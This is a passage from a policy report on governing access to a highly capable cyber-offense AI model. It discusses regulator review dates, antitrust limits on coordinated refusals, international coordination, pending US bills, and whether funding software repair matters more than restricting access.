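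A restriction should end on a fixed date unless the regulator shows evidence for renewing it. The regulator should review it sooner if a comparable model becomes available for anyone to download. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months. A restriction based on that forecast should have had its first review by December.

### Coordination among rival vendors

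If a developer refuses a class of customer on its own, those customers may buy from a rival instead, as OpenAI's and Google's sales to the Singapore units of Chinese companies suggest. Competing developers could prevent this by agreeing on whom to refuse, but such an agreement can break US antitrust law, even when the motive is safety.

Developers have reason to worry that coordinating on safety will expose them to antitrust claims. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down that month, and that OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to do so. The same month, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made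 illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, whereas OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said safety work need not wait for one.

The lawsuit concerns the pace of development, not the choice of customers. A joint refusal to sell might be easier to challenge in court because each refused customer could show its losses.

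A government rule that binds every developer avoids the antitrust problem because the companies don't need to make an agreement with each other. Each developer could also independently adopt a standard published by an outside body. RUSI thinks a shared standard would make it easier for developers to resist government pressure, which each now faces alone. Antitrust authorities could help by saying in advance what competitors may tell each other, for example about accounts they suspect of misuse.

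### Coordination among countries

Countries with frontier AI developers could tell each other which buyers they have refused, as EU members do when they deny export licences. A country approached by a buyer rejected elsewhere would then know about the refusal, but could still make its own decision.

Allies will cooperate only if they expect to keep their own access. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* argues that US leverage will last only while American models stay well ahead and the terms of access stay credible. The June order damaged that credibility because the EU lost its offer of access to Mythos within days. Conner asks whether the unpublished framework allows developers to share models with foreign governments.

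RUSI warns that exclusion will push countries toward open-weight models or toward building their own. A group of British companies has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and Latin America already has a regional model, Latam-GPT. These projects may never catch up with the frontier, but if one did, the US government would have helped create a supplier that its rules do not bind.

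### What the three proposals in Congress leave out

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main US proposals on frontier AI, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. The comparison mentions no provision in any of the three for assessing displacement before blocking a model or measuring it afterwards.

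The omission matters less than it would in a law that restricts certain customers. A blocked model is unavailable to everyone, so the vendor cannot sell it to another class of buyer. Customers are more likely to switch to a foreign or open-weight model that the regulator has no power over.

| Proposal | Main power | Where displacement could arise |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards | Customers may turn to foreign models if the government blocks an American one |
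| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a model's release | A long wait for approval gives foreign rivals time to win customers |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and can limit how fast capabilities grow | Developers could move research abroad to avoid the limits |

The last column is a judgement about incentives, not something that Hashim and colleagues report.

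The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting the needs of a displacement assessment, because evaluators who test models inside several companies could compare a restricted model with its American substitutes. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. This liability would discourage careless releases but do little about customers who deliberately misuse a model.

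The act's timetable is a weakness. The government could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, officials could halt a model without most of the system meant to guide them, much as in June 2026.

The bill's sponsors promise due process and say the emergency power would target models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). One sponsor, Don Beyer, said in November that they were still seeking advice on the text, so they could still add a clause. It could require the Commerce Department to publish a list of the nearest substitutes within 60 days of any blocking order, and to state what would end the order.

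### Are the current limits excessive?

The Stimson Center argues that restricting access works only briefly, because other developers catch up. It cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models trail the frontier by six to nine months, and concludes that an open model with Mythos's dangerous abilities will be widely available by about mid-2027. On this view, time and money spent keeping people out would be better spent repairing vulnerable software. Meanwhile, the Trump administration has proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's budget for 2027.

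Stimson also objects that restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and agencies, and that governments can use them to punish developers they dislike. It concedes that a temporary limit may have been right for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind.

The best argument for a short delay is that defenders can use the time to patch flaws. Anthropic estimated in May that it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers and that 75 had been patched, though it may have missed some patches. Releasing Mythos to everyone at that point would have helped attackers find the hundreds of flaws still open.

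The same figures support Stimson's case for funding repairs. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they could not keep up. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reported that experts in October still considered repair the real bottleneck. If nobody pays for repairs, restricting access mostly postpones the danger. But a government can both fund repairs and limit access, and the proposed budget cut was a separate choice.

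Stimson's criticism is strongest against the June order and the unpublished framework because they shut out defenders or left them unsure of the rules. It is weaker against Glasswing, which gave defenders access first and has since expanded it. An expiry date and published criteria would address much of the objection about power, though a company or agency would still decide who gets access.

### Objections to planning for displacement

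Vendors can use displacement as an argument against any rule. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argues that tighter chip controls would speed up China's move to its own chips, and Nvidia would profit from looser ones. He may still be right, so a regulator should test such claims rather than accept them outright or dismiss them as self-interested. It can ask the vendor to name the buyers or suppliers it has in mind and provide the relevant records. If a vendor warns that it will have to sell to a riskier buyer, the regulator can bar that sale too.

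It is also fair to say that forecasts of displacement are unreliable. Rhodium Group estimates how much more computing power the United States will have than Chinese firms in 2030, and its answers vary widely:

| US policy | If China struggles to expand chip production | If China succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Looser, transactional approach | 5 times as much | 3 times as much |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times as much | 5 times as much |

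China's success in making chips matters about as much as US policy does, and nobody can predict it with confidence. But strict enforcement leaves a larger American lead whether or not China succeeds. A regulator often needs to know only whether one option is better across the plausible range of forecasts. Where the answer changes with the forecast, as with the ban on penetration testers, a short restriction with an early review is safer than a permanent one.

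A different objection is that some sales are wrong whatever other vendors do. A developer asked to help a government hunt down journalists should refuse, even if a competitor will accept. The leakage rate would then be close to 1, meaning the refusal prevents little harm, but the developer would still be responsible for taking part if it agreed.

That is a good reason to keep a short list of sales to refuse regardless of the displacement estimate. The estimate is still worth making, because the journalists are in the same danger if the competitor supplies the tool. A government that refuses the sale on principle can also warn the people at risk and press the competitor's government to refuse too.
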